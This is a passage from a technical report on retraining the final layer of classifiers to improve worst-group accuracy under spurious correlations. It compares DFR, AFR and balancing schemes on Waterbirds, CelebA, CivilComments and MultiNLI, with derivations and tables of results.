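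Kirichenko and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind when they retrained different numbers of layers from scratch on balanced validation data. Retraining only the final layer gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while also retraining the last block of convolutional layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%. The extra layers may have started to memorise the new photographs. The drops could also have occurred because those layers had lost what they learned from the full training set, and good features are hard to learn from a few hundred pictures. This second explanation applies less to Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, because their network kept its earlier weights and trained further.

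## Overfitting when the retraining examples are new but few

Training hasn't shifted the features of held-out examples, but a new final layer can still memorise the examples if there are too few. DFR's balanced subsample of the Waterbirds validation set has 133 photographs from each of four groups, 532 in all, and the layer has 2,048 weights to fit to them.

### How chance directions fit a small retraining set

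To see what so many weights can do, suppose all 2,048 features are pure noise, independent of each other and of the label, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a sample of *n* examples, a noise feature still has some correlation with the label by chance, typically about 1/√*n*, which is 0.04 for 532 photographs. Now give every feature a weight equal to its chance correlation:

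*w* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

The score of training example *i*, counted as positive on the correct side, is

*y*ᵢ(*w*·*z*ᵢ) = ‖*z*ᵢ‖²/*n* + (1/*n*) Σₖ≠ᵢ *y*ᵢ*y*ₖ(*z*ₖ·*z*ᵢ)

The first term is the example's contribution to its own score. With *d* features, ‖*z*ᵢ‖² is close to *d*, so this term is about *d*/*n*. The second term comes from all the other examples and is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about √(*d*/*n*). The layer therefore classifies a training example correctly with a probability of about

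Φ(√(*d*/*n*))

With 2,048 features and 532 examples, accuracy on the retraining examples is 97.5%. Further fitting classifies the remaining examples correctly, because there are fewer examples than weights. The first term is absent for new examples, so accuracy on them is 50%.

The result depends only on the ratio of features to examples. With ten examples per feature, the same weights would classify just 62% of the training set correctly. The table gives this ratio for several balanced subsamples. BERT has 768 final-layer features.

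| Balanced subsample | Examples | Features | Features per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training set | 224 | 2,048 | 9.1 |
| Waterbirds, validation set | 532 | 2,048 | 3.8 |
| CelebA, validation set | 728 | 2,048 | 2.8 |
| CelebA, training set | 5,548 | 2,048 | 0.37 |
| MultiNLI, validation set | 3,678 | 768 | 0.21 |

Real features aren't pure noise, and a layer that identifies the bird well can fit the examples with less reliance on chance correlations. Wrong labels make overfitting easier to see, because no general pattern can fit them. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, fitted linear layers to frozen ImageNet features of 5,000 small photographs in ten classes. With correct labels, a layer on the 1,280 features of one network reached 88.8% test accuracy. When they made 40% of the training labels wrong, accuracy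 on correctly labelled test images fell to 49.0%. Keeping only the 60 or so directions in which the features varied most raised it to 85.0%. The frozen network had not trained on the wrong labels, so the layer itself must have fitted them, largely through the directions in which the features vary little.

That experiment had about four examples per feature, so a layer can overfit badly even when the examples outnumber the features. But this happened only with a great many wrong labels. When the labels were correct, discarding directions made almost no difference.

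### What an L1 penalty does

DFR protects against chance directions mainly through its L1 penalty, λ Σⱼ|*w*ⱼ|, where λ sets the strength. The noise-only weights show why this should work better than the more common L2 penalty on the weight vector's squared length.

Shrinking those weights until the average training score is 1 makes their squared length *n*/*d*, or 0.26, and the sum of their absolute values √(2*n*/π), or about 18. A layer that uses one perfect feature, equal to +1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird, gives every example a score of 1, and its squared length and sum of absolute values are both 1. The L2 penalty is therefore smaller for the noise weights than for the perfect feature, but the L1 penalty is about 18 times larger.

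The contrast is smaller if several features carry the same information about the bird. Spreading a weight of 1 evenly over *k* identical features reduces the squared length to 1/*k* but leaves the sum of absolute values at 1. With four or more such features, the L2 penalty also favours the bird, though only slightly when there are only four.

The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero because a feature gets a non-zero weight only if moving its weight away from zero reduces the loss faster than it increases the penalty, which grows at a constant rate λ. An L2 penalty is almost flat near zero, so even a weak chance correlation gives a feature a small weight, and the effects of these weights add up across 2,048 features.

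When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The CelebA drop amounts to about four photographs if blond men were the worst group, and the standard deviation with the penalty was 1.1 points. The drop was larger on Waterbirds, as expected from its higher ratio of features to examples, but two datasets can't establish a trend.

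The unpenalised layer was still almost 13 points better than the original ERM layer on Waterbirds, so overfitting a small set of new examples removed some, but far from all, of the benefit of retraining.

These results show that some penalty is useful, but they don't show that it has to be L1. LaBonte and colleagues' reimplementation with an L2 penalty came close to the original results on Waterbirds and CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves switched to L2 for a set of 45,000 ImageNet photographs, where the examples far outnumbered the features. In Wang and Zhang's experiments, a tuned L2 penalty on all the features beat discarding directions in every noisy setting. The margin was 0.6 to 2.7 points when both methods used a tuned penalty.

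Reducing the number of features has had mixed results elsewhere. *Freeze then Train* (2022) compressed the final-layer features to 64 dimensions before retraining the layer. Averaged over several noise settings, worst-group accuracy with the compressed features was 93.2% on Waterbirds and 94.2% on CelebA, compared with 93.1% and 94.5% with all the features. The discarded dimensions evidently contained little that was useful, but keeping them did no harm.

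With only a handful of examples, compression can help more. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, used the large original dataset to find a few directions that each predict the label and are at right angles to one another. They then fitted a linear layer to those directions alone, using a very small number of new examples. For *d* directions and *M* examples, their bound on the extra error is, up to constants and a term that doesn't involve *d*,

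‖*w*\* − Π*w*\*‖ + √(*d*/*M*)

Here *w*\* is the ideal weight vector for the new data, and Π*w*\* is the part of it that the chosen directions can represent. Using fewer directions shrinks the second term but may enlarge the first.

On Living17, a collection of animal photographs whose test subtypes differ from the training ones, Chen and colleagues' method reached 91.2% average accuracy with one new example per class, compared with 87.1% for ordinary final-layer retraining. With five examples per class, the advantage nearly disappeared, at 99.2% versus 98.8%. On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA where the old association no longer held, they found that the layer needed more directions. This makes sense because the directions that best predict the label in the original data are likely to rely on the background.

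Each of these remedies has a setting to tune, and tuning also requires minority examples. The half of the Waterbirds validation set that DFR uses to choose its penalty contains about 66 waterbirds on land, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that a shortage of minority examples made tuning unreliable for the methods they compared.

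### Averaging several fits and retraining more layers

DFR also averages the weights it fits on ten balanced subsamples, which helps. Since the layer is linear, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the ten scores. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got about 85% worst-group accuracy from a single fit and 88.6% from an average of three. Averaging more fits brought little improvement.

Averaging over fits to different subsamples helped less on Waterbirds, probably because of the group sizes. Every subsample contains all of the smallest group, so chance correlations among those examples are the same in each fit and don't average out. On CelebA, only the 182 blond men stay the same, and the other three-quarters of the subsample changes. On Waterbirds, each of the two waterbird groups has 133 photographs, so half the subsample never changes. The landbirds do change, but there are only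 933 to draw from. Averaging lets the layer use more of the majority data while keeping the groups balanced, but it can't make up for a shortage of minority examples.

If 2,048 weights are too many to retrain on 500 photographs, retraining millions should be much worse. The table adds whole-network results to Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of the final layer with the last block. In the first four rows, the retrained layers started from random weights, and the remaining layers kept their weights from training on the full training set. In the last row, the whole network started from ImageNet weights and was not trained on the original training set.

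| Part retrained | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last block of layers | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers, from random weights | 35.6 | 77.8 |
| All layers, from ImageNet weights | 89.3 | 84.4 |

The last row shows that most of the drop to 35.6% comes from discarding the pretrained weights, so the figure is weaker evidence of overfitting than it appears. Retraining all the layers on the same few hundred photographs, starting from those weights, gave 89.3%. A final layer fitted to frozen ImageNet features had reached 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. Letting the other layers change as well therefore did no harm on Waterbirds and helped by 11 points on CelebA.

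The number of adjustable weights predicts overfitting poorly in a deep network, because the initial weights and the length of training matter a great deal. The ratio of features to examples is more informative for a single linear layer trained to convergence.

### How the ratio changes the best loss weights

Stromberg and colleagues' corrected loss weight, given earlier, applies when the ratio δ = *d*/*n* is between 0 and 1. This range lies between plentiful data, where the class ratio is the right weight, and separable data, where weights lose their influence. The derivation shows that the correction compensates for a form of memorising.

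In their model, the features in each class follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction, centred on μ for the rare class and −μ for the common one. Let *s* be the length of μ, α the length of the layer's weight vector, γ the component of that vector along μ, and *b* the layer's constant. The error rates are

rare class: *Q*((γ*s* + *b*)/α)

common class: *Q*((γ*s* − *b*)/α)

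where *Q*(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*. The two are equal when *b* = 0, so the task is to find the loss weight ρ for the rare class that makes the fitted constant zero.

A squared loss trains the layer to give each example a score of 1 on the correct side. The fitted constant balances the two classes' total shortfalls from that target, with the rare class's shortfalls multiplied by ρ. If *b* = 0, new examples of both classes fall short by the same average amount. Training examples fall short by less, because fitting an example reduces its own shortfall by a fraction *h*. In a least-squares fit with *d* weights, these fractions add up to *d* over the whole dataset, so they average δ.

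Let π be the rare class's share of the data. At the weight that makes *b* zero, the equations of Stromberg and colleagues imply that each class accounts for half of the total:

*h*_rare = δ/(2π) and *h*_common = δ/(2(1 − π))

The remaining shortfalls balance when

ρπ(1 − *h*_rare) = (1 − π)(1 − *h*_common)

Solving for ρ and writing the result in numbers of examples gives

ρ = (*n*_common − *d*/2) / (*n*_rare − *d*/2)

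This is a simpler form of their formula. The earlier example, with a class ratio of 4 and a corrected weight of 7, corresponds to 800 common examples, 200 rare ones and 200 features. Subtracting half the number of features, 100, from each count gives 700/100. Fitting removes half of each rare example's shortfall but only an eighth of each common example's, so the rare class needs extra weight. If the rare class has *d*/2 examples or fewer, equal errors would require *h*_rare to be at least 1, so no weight can make the errors equal.

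Correcting the weight doesn't remove the overfitting. In the same example, with each class centre two standard deviations from the midpoint, the error with the corrected weight was 5.5%, compared with 2.3% for unlimited data. Solving the equations numerically gives a worst-class error of about 5.7% for the usual weight of 4. Subsampling gave 9.1%, so nearly all the advantage over subsampling comes from keeping the data rather than from correcting the weight.

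The weight that equalises the two classes' errors can leave both higher than a smaller weight would. Stromberg and colleagues' proof that their weight minimises the worst-class error assumes that a larger weight always lowers the rare class's error and raises the common class's. This held in their simulations except when the classes were very far apart, but it can also fail near the limit on *d*. Suppose there are 900 common examples, 100 rare ones and 150 features, with the same distance between the classes. The corrected weight is 33, and both errors are 7.3%. With the usual weight of 9, the equations give 6.6% for the rare class and 3.7% for the common one. A weight as large as 33 makes the layer fit random variation in the 100 rare examples too closely.

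Stromberg and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 and then refitted its final layer on small samples of held-out data, using a squared loss and many different weights. They repeated each fit on ten samples. One task was to recognise straight hair in CelebA portraits, where 21% of the people have it. Another used small photographs of trucks and aeroplanes, 9% of which showed aeroplanes.

The layers had between 128 and 512 features, but for *d* Stromberg and colleagues used the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the features' variance, which was three for CelebA and two for the vehicles. For 20 portraits, the formula then gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight had a much lower worst-class error. On the vehicles, the formula predicted the best weight quite well, although a sample of 20 contained only one or two aeroplanes. In a test with deer and horses, *d* was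 nine and the formula had no solution for 20 examples. Consistent with this, the two classes' errors never became equal, even at a weight of 60.

On 1,000 portraits, the corrected and usual weights are nearly the same, and neither was the best. Stromberg and colleagues suggest that the validation and test sets may differ slightly. All these experiments concern rare classes, not groups defined by a spurious feature, so they are better evidence for the general mechanism than for any particular minority-group weight.

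Replacing hundreds of features with two or three is also the weakest step. Twenty examples with at least 128 features are almost certainly separable, but the weights clearly mattered. Either the layer made little use of the remaining directions, or 30 epochs weren't enough for it to use them. Wang and Zhang's results show that a layer can use low-variance directions to fit its training labels. The effective number of features therefore probably depends on the penalty, feature scaling and training length, as well as on the variance.

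### Balanced sampling compared with subsampling

Sampling every group equally often from the full retraining set has the same average effect as weighting the groups. On the same held-out data, it scored 20.6 points lower than DFR's subsampling on CelebA (67.7% against 88.3%) but only 3.7 points lower on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the Waterbirds validation set already being fairly balanced.

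They conclude that subsampling is important, but the two procedures also differed in other ways. DFR used an L1 penalty and averaged ten fits. The layer with balanced sampling came from a single run of ten epochs of stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate that fell from 0.2 to zero. In separate tests on CelebA, removing the penalty lowered the score by 2.3 points, and removing the averaging lowered it by about 3.3. If those losses add up, they explain less than six of the 20.6 points. But no experiment removed both at once or used the same optimiser for both procedures, so the share due to subsampling remains uncertain.

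Balanced sampling repeats the rare examples many times. The CelebA validation set has 19,867 portraits, of which 182 show blond men. If an epoch draws as many portraits as the set contains, each portrait of a blond man appears about 27 times per epoch, and each portrait of a woman who isn't blond appears about 0.6 times. Over ten epochs, each portrait of a blond man appears about 270 times.

Another possible explanation comes from the formula for loss weights. If we treat blond men as the rare class and count all 2,048 features, *n*_rare − *d*/2 = 182 − 1,024, which is far below zero, so no weight could bring their error down to that of everyone else. The comparison is loose, because blond men are a group within a class and the effective number of features may be much smaller. But it shows that a large retraining set can still be too small for its rarest group.

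Subsampling balances the groups by cutting each one to the size of the smallest, which discards data. On CelebA, each fit uses 728 of the 19,867 portraits. Delzer and Bender point out that the problem gets worse with more classes or several spurious features at once, because the data then split into more and smaller groups. The few examples left may no longer represent their groups.

### When the retraining set contains only minority groups

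If someone tries to avoid this shortage by collecting only minority examples, since those are the ones the network gets wrong, the new layer can fail without memorising anything. In a Waterbirds retraining set made up of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the background predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse, so the layer can learn to classify any bird on land as a waterbird.

The earlier example with a core feature of 0.5 and a background feature of ±1 shows the result. A waterbird on land has the features (0.5, −1), and landbirds on water have the same values with the signs reversed. The shortest weight vector that gives them all a score of 1 is (0.4, −0.8). A waterbird on water then scores

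0.4 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and the layer calls it a landbird. New waterbirds on land score 1, just like those in the retraining set, so the layer has learned a rule that generalises perfectly well to the groups it was fitted on.

Worst-group accuracy is low in both kinds of failure, but the groups that do badly are different. A layer that has memorised its minority examples does badly on new examples from the same groups, while a layer with a reversed shortcut does well on those and badly on the majority groups. Testing only on minority photographs would therefore miss a reversed shortcut. Chen and colleagues, for instance, fitted layers to a "Minority" version of Waterbirds and tested them on the same distribution, where a reversed shortcut would have raised accuracy. That was reasonable because they wanted to adapt a model to one distribution at a time.

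More minority examples don't prevent this failure, and neither does averaging or an L1 penalty, since a single strong background feature is exactly what an L1 penalty favours. What matters is the mixture of groups. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and a fraction *q* of the retraining set comes from minority groups. In the model with one noisy core feature and one spurious feature, a squared loss and unlimited data give the background a weight proportional to

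σ²_core(1 − 2*q*)

The weight is positive when majority examples dominate, zero when *q* is one half, and negative when minority examples dominate. It is larger when the core feature is noisier, because the background then adds more to what the bird alone can predict. DFR avoids both versions of the shortcut by drawing equally from all groups. Even in the experiment where they withheld the minority groups from the extractor, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the final layer on both majority and minority photographs.

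## Held-out data or better group balance: what makes retraining work

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues found that refitting the final layer could raise worst-group accuracy by 17 points or more, even on data as skewed as the original training set. This is surprising if the mixture of groups matters so much. Later work by some of the same researchers still pointed to group balance as the explanation, rather than memorisation. Memorisation had seemed a natural explanation because the feature extractor had not seen the retraining examples before.

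### A gain from splitting the training set

LaBonte and colleagues split each training set at random, trained the whole network with ERM on 95% of the examples, and refitted the final layer on the other 5%. For comparison, they trained another network with ERM on all the data. At every stage they used class-balanced sampling, which draws each label equally often and ignores the groups within a label. They tuned nothing, so they needed no group labels even for choosing a model. They repeated the experiment with half of the validation set added to the data before the split.

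| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set: ERM on everything | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 67.4 ± 2.4 |
| Training set: split and refitted | 72.4 ± 3.5 | 74.1 ± 2.1 | 80.7 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 1.1 |
| With validation data: ERM on everything | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
| With validation data: split and refitted | 83.1 ± 2.7 | 71.3 ± 3.2 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 65.6 ± 2.4 |

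A random split leaves the minority groups equally rare in both parts, and the two methods used the same data. LaBonte and colleagues called the gain a "free lunch" and did not explain it. They reported a largest improvement of 17 points, which matches a separate comparison where CivilComments rose from 60.2% to 77.9%. The largest improvement in the results above is 20.5 points.

Only some datasets gained. Results on Waterbirds didn't improve with the training set alone, perhaps because 5% of it contains only about three waterbirds on land. Results on MultiNLI got worse. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that ERM still needed more data on MultiNLI, since adding validation examples raised its accuracy, and that splitting helps only when the network can train well without the held-out examples.

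### The neural collapse hypothesis

Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, set out to explain the free lunch. They started from neural collapse, which other researchers had observed late in the training of deep networks. In neural collapse, the feature vectors of each class's training examples move towards their mean until they are nearly identical. The features of examples that the network hasn't trained on don't collapse in this way.

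Their hypothesis had three steps:

1. During ERM training, the features of all waterbirds collapse to one mean. Since 95% of the waterbirds are on water, that mean mostly reflects birds on water, and the final layer learns to use the background.
2. Held-out features don't collapse. The held-out waterbirds on land stay away from the mean, where the new layer has to deal with them.
3. Gradient descent moves the new layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which ignores the spurious feature under the conditions that Chaudhuri and colleagues described.

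As in the memorisation account, training would distort the features of the training examples but not those of new ones. However, the distortion would affect every training example in a class and wouldn't depend on details specific to each photograph.

To measure collapse, let Σ_A be the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_R the covariance of the class means around their own average, and *C* the number of classes. The measure is

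NC₁ = (1/*C*) tr(Σ_A Σ_R⁺)

where Σ_R⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_R, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For two classes this simplifies to

NC₁ = 2*v*/*D*²

where *D* is the distance between the two class means and *v* is the variance within classes along the line that joins them. If the means are 4 apart and the variance is 1, NC₁ is 0.125. Under complete collapse it is zero.

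Hill and colleagues used 100,352 features for ResNet-50, so storing the two matrices to calculate the trace exactly would have taken about 150 GiB of memory. They instead estimated the trace by drawing random vectors *z* and averaging *z*ᵀ*Mz*, where *M* is the product of the two matrices. This only requires multiplying the matrices by vectors, which a computer can do one example at a time without storing the matrices. They used ten random vectors for the image networks and three for the language networks.

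The features did not collapse on any of the four benchmarks. NC₁ fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. A small Swin Transformer, an image network with a different architecture, gave similar results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

This test seems to include variation between image positions that the final layer never receives, which weakens it. The final layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 numbers, whereas 100,352 (49 × 2,048) is the size of the network's output before it averages over a 7 × 7 grid of positions. The averaged features could have collapsed further than these figures suggest, although nothing in the results indicates that they did.

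The third step was no better supported. The refitted layers were still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual training. Hill and colleagues also checked whether groups with a larger minimum margin on the held-out set had higher test accuracy. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, and close to zero on CivilComments. This is weak evidence either way, because they took the minimum over correctly classified examples only. In a large group, some correctly classified example will nearly always lie close to the boundary, however well the group does as a whole. Zhang, one of the co-authors, reports in a 2025 thesis, *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, that group accuracy was more closely related to the average margin.

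### Retraining at equal group balance

After rejecting their first hypothesis, Hill and colleagues tested whether retraining helps only when the retraining set has better group balance. They defined the group ratio as the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples within each class. They deleted data to set this ratio to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the examples that trained the extractor and for the held-out examples. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. The ERM networks used for comparison also trained on the held-out examples, so retraining did not benefit from extra data.

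Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the ERM training set. It did worse than ERM when the held-out set's ratio was lower, and about the same when the ratios were equal, most noticeably on CivilComments.

Hill and colleagues also report the correlation between the two accuracies. It averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.79 on MultiNLI and about 0.74 on CelebA, where it dropped to 0.35 for a held-out ratio of 0.2. These correlations are less informative than the direct comparison because even a high one can't rule out a separate benefit from held-out data. Two accuracies that both rise with group balance will be highly correlated even if one is always ten points above the other.

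That new data doesn't help by itself is easy to see in the earlier model with one core and one spurious feature. Suppose the retraining set is so large that the layer can't memorise any of it, the spurious feature has no noise, σ²_core is 1, and the loss is the squared loss. For a group ratio *r*, let ρ = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). Solving for the best weights gives an accuracy on new minority examples of

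Φ(1 − ρ/(1 − ρ²))

| Group ratio | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority accuracy (%) | 0 | 7 | 42 | 73 | 84 |

When retrained on a held-out set with 5% as many minority examples as majority examples, the final layer learns the same shortcut again. It hasn't memorised any examples, and a fresh sample with the same ratio would lead to the same weights.

But equal groups aren't always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1. Hill and colleagues attribute this to training on this dataset requiring more majority examples than an even split provides, and they cite other work on how to weight its groups.

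### How balancing the classes also balances the groups

LaBonte and colleagues balanced only the classes, but this also changes the balance of the groups. Toxic comments that don't mention an identity make up 4.7% of the CivilComments validation set but about 42% of its toxic comments, so giving each class half the weight raises their share to 21%. The table shows the smallest group's share of each validation set before and after class balancing, calculated the same way. It also shows the accuracies that LaBonte and colleagues got when they refitted the layer on half of each set with no balancing, balanced classes, and balanced groups.

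| | Smallest group's share, before (%) | After class balancing (%) | Accuracy, no balancing (%) | Accuracy, classes balanced (%) | Accuracy, groups balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1 | 25.0 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 3.0 | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| CivilComments | 4.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7 | 0.7 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

Class-balanced retraining does about as well as group-balanced retraining on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where balancing the classes nearly balances the groups. On CelebA, the groups remain very uneven after class balancing, and so does performance across them. MultiNLI's classes were already balanced, so class balancing has no effect there. Because all the retraining examples were held-out data, these results are good evidence that group balance has a large effect of its own.

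A more detailed CelebA experiment by LaBonte and colleagues supports this. They kept the retraining set at 368 portraits with balanced classes and replaced blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23, and 61.1% with two or three. Even 61.1% was well above the 44.1% of ERM without class balancing. On CivilComments, a similar replacement of toxic comments that mention an identity barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 75.3% and 76.1%.

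This still doesn't explain the free lunch, because the ERM networks in that experiment were also trained with balanced classes. Hill and colleagues attribute it to an unusually weak baseline. Class-balanced sampling draws each toxic comment about 4.4 times per epoch and each non-toxic comment about 0.6 times. Training whole networks this way for long causes the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues found on CelebA and CivilComments in 2024. A mixed method, which first discards some of the larger class and then samples the classes equally, eased the collapse and outperformed the other balancing methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

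Hill and colleagues therefore trained ERM networks without class balancing and with each of three balancing methods (sampling, loss weights and deletion), then retrained the final layer of each network in the same four ways. Without class balancing, retraining was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets. With class balancing, retraining could usually match the best ERM network, even when the extractor came from a network whose worst-group accuracy had collapsed. It beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation in three cases, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments. They suggest these gains may reflect the particular examples in the retraining set.

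### Balancing groups by the network's own mistakes

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, found a way to get closer to group balance without training on group labels. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training set and refits the final layer on the remaining 20%. Each retraining example gets a fixed weight:

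μᵢ = β_yᵢ exp(−γ*p̂*ᵢ) / Σⱼ β_yⱼ exp(−γ*p̂*ⱼ)

Here *p̂*ᵢ is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct label, β_yᵢ is one divided by the number of retraining examples with that label, and γ sets how strongly AFR upweights examples with low *p̂*ᵢ. AFR minimises the weighted loss plus a penalty for moving the final layer away from its original weights.

With γ = 4.4, an example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.1 has about 50 times the weight of one at 0.99 from the same class. Many of the examples with low probabilities are from minority groups. On Waterbirds, this γ gave waterbirds on land 31% of the total weight and landbirds on water 15%, although they are about 1% and 4% of the photographs. Setting γ to zero leaves only the class weights, so AFR becomes class-balanced retraining.

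Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 72.6%, 47.2% and 67.9% for ERM. CelebA was harder to balance because the network also does rather badly on blond women, who outnumber blond men 16 to 1. Much of the extra weight therefore went to the women. When Qiu and colleagues balanced the weights using the true groups on the same held-out portraits, worst-group accuracy rose to as much as 86%. They also trained a small network to choose weights from the predicted probabilities and the label, but it couldn't balance the groups either.

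Group labels still help in tuning AFR's settings, but very few are enough. AFR achieved nearly its full improvement when tuned with five labelled Waterbirds photographs. DFR, which fitted its final layer to the same five photographs, overfitted and performed worse than ERM.

Hill and colleagues count AFR as another case of implicit group balancing, and the CelebA result supports them. But AFR needs held-out data to balance the groups. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on 70% of Waterbirds and found that it correctly classified all 38 of the waterbirds on land it was trained on, but only 8 of the 18 it wasn't. On the training photographs, memorisation would make *p̂*ᵢ high for minority and majority examples alike, so the AFR weights would barely distinguish them.

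Examples the network has already seen can still be useful for this purpose. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed perturbation to the training inputs of a fully trained network. Predictions flipped far more often on examples that broke the spurious correlation than on the rest, even though the two groups no longer differed clearly in loss. Using the fragile examples to rebalance training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. Kumar attributes the fragility to the network fitting those examples through details specific to each input, which is close to what this report means by memorisation. Another possible explanation is that they lie close to the decision boundary.

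### Whether seen examples would have done as well

Hill and colleagues retrained only on examples that the extractor had not seen. They compared this with ERM, and never with retraining on reused data. The DFR experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues compared held-out with reused data at equal group balance. CelebA shows how the two findings fit together:

| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA (%) | Groups as skewed as in training | Groups balanced |
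|---|---|---|
| Final layer fitted to seen data | 44.1 | 80.7 |
| Final layer fitted to held-out data | 45.4 | 88.3 |

The left column shows results from LaBonte and colleagues without class balancing, and its upper figure is for the original ERM layer. The right column shows results from Kirichenko and colleagues. The implementations differ, so small gaps mean little, but the pattern is clear enough. Balancing the groups adds 37 to 43 points. Held-out data adds almost nothing when the groups are skewed and 7.6 points when they are balanced.

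A plausible reason is that blond men make up less than 1% of a skewed retraining set, so they have little influence on the final layer whether or not training has distorted their features. In a balanced set they are a quarter of the data, so the layer can learn to rely on whatever makes them easy to classify, including features that reflect memorisation.

Hill and colleagues' results therefore rule out a strong version of the memorisation account, which holds that ERM fails on rare groups mainly because it fitted its final layer to memorised features, and that refitting the layer on any new data would fix this. The results are consistent with the weaker claim that, once the groups are balanced, new examples are better for retraining than ones the extractor has seen.

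LaBonte and colleagues had already run a test close to the missing comparison in 2023. They retrained the final layer on either the network's original training data or a held-out split, and balanced the classes in both cases. The split was random, so each group made up about the same share of both datasets.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
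| Class-balanced ERM | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 67.4 ± 2.4 |
| Refitted on seen data | 71.0 ± 2.5 | 66.9 ± 1.4 | 61.9 ± 0.8 | 67.0 ± 1.5 |
| Refitted on held-out data | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 77.9 ± 1.5 | 63.0 ± 1.5 |

Refitting on seen data gave roughly the same accuracy as the original layer on every dataset. Hill and colleagues attribute the recovery on CivilComments to training a linear layer on fixed features, which avoids the instability of training a whole network with repeated examples. If that were enough, refitting on seen data should also have recovered the nearly 18 points, but it recovered less than two. The weak baseline and the memorisation may even reflect the same problem, since LaBonte and colleagues blamed the collapse on overfitting the minority group within the rarer class.

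The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the held-out figures are the best of four ways of splitting the data and the number of training epochs differed between the two kinds of refitting. These differences could account for much of the gap on Waterbirds and CelebA, but probably not for the 16-point gap on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, held-out data did worse, as it had in the main experiment.

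Other results suggest that group balance doesn't determine everything. When Hill and colleagues trained whole networks and balanced the groups by repeating examples or weighting the loss, worst-group accuracy still collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments. When they refitted the final layer on CelebA, deleting examples worked better than either method. But LaBonte and colleagues, using the same optimiser for both, got 88.1% by deleting examples and 87.0% by sampling the groups equally. So the 20-point gap that Kirichenko and colleagues found between those two procedures probably came mostly from how they fitted the layer.

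The choice of retraining examples may matter too. LaBonte and colleagues selected the held-out examples on which the final network and an earlier version of it disagreed most, then continued training the old final layer on them. This reached 83.9% on CelebA, ten points above class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set, even though only about 2% of the selected portraits showed blond men. But a random selection reached 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so much of the improvement may have come from adjusting the old layer on a small set instead of fitting a new one.

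The CelebA results are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the memorisation account. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the network correctly classified only 46.3% of the blond men it had trained on, compared with 35.5% of those it hadn't, so it had memorised at most some of them. Yet in their tests, refitting on seen data did about 20 points worse than refitting on new data. If the network in that comparison had fitted its blond men no more closely, then training can make examples much less useful for retraining well before the network classifies them correctly.

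## Where minority examples are memorised, and what happens when memorisation is blocked

Refitting the final layer can't erase anything that the earlier layers have memorised, because those layers stay frozen. It therefore matters where the network stores the memorised details of rare examples. Researchers have looked for these details by damaging small parts of trained networks. They have also tried to prevent memorisation during training, which better tests whether it causes errors on minority groups.

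### Switching off a few channels

You et al. trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and then set one, two or three of its about 26,600 channels to zero. A channel is the output of one filter in a convolutional layer. They ranked the channels either by magnitude, which is the length of the channel's weight vector, or by gradient. For the gradient ranking, they differentiated the loss on one group with respect to each channel's weights and put the channels with the longest gradients first. Each group therefore has its own gradient ranking, while the magnitude ranking is the same for all four.

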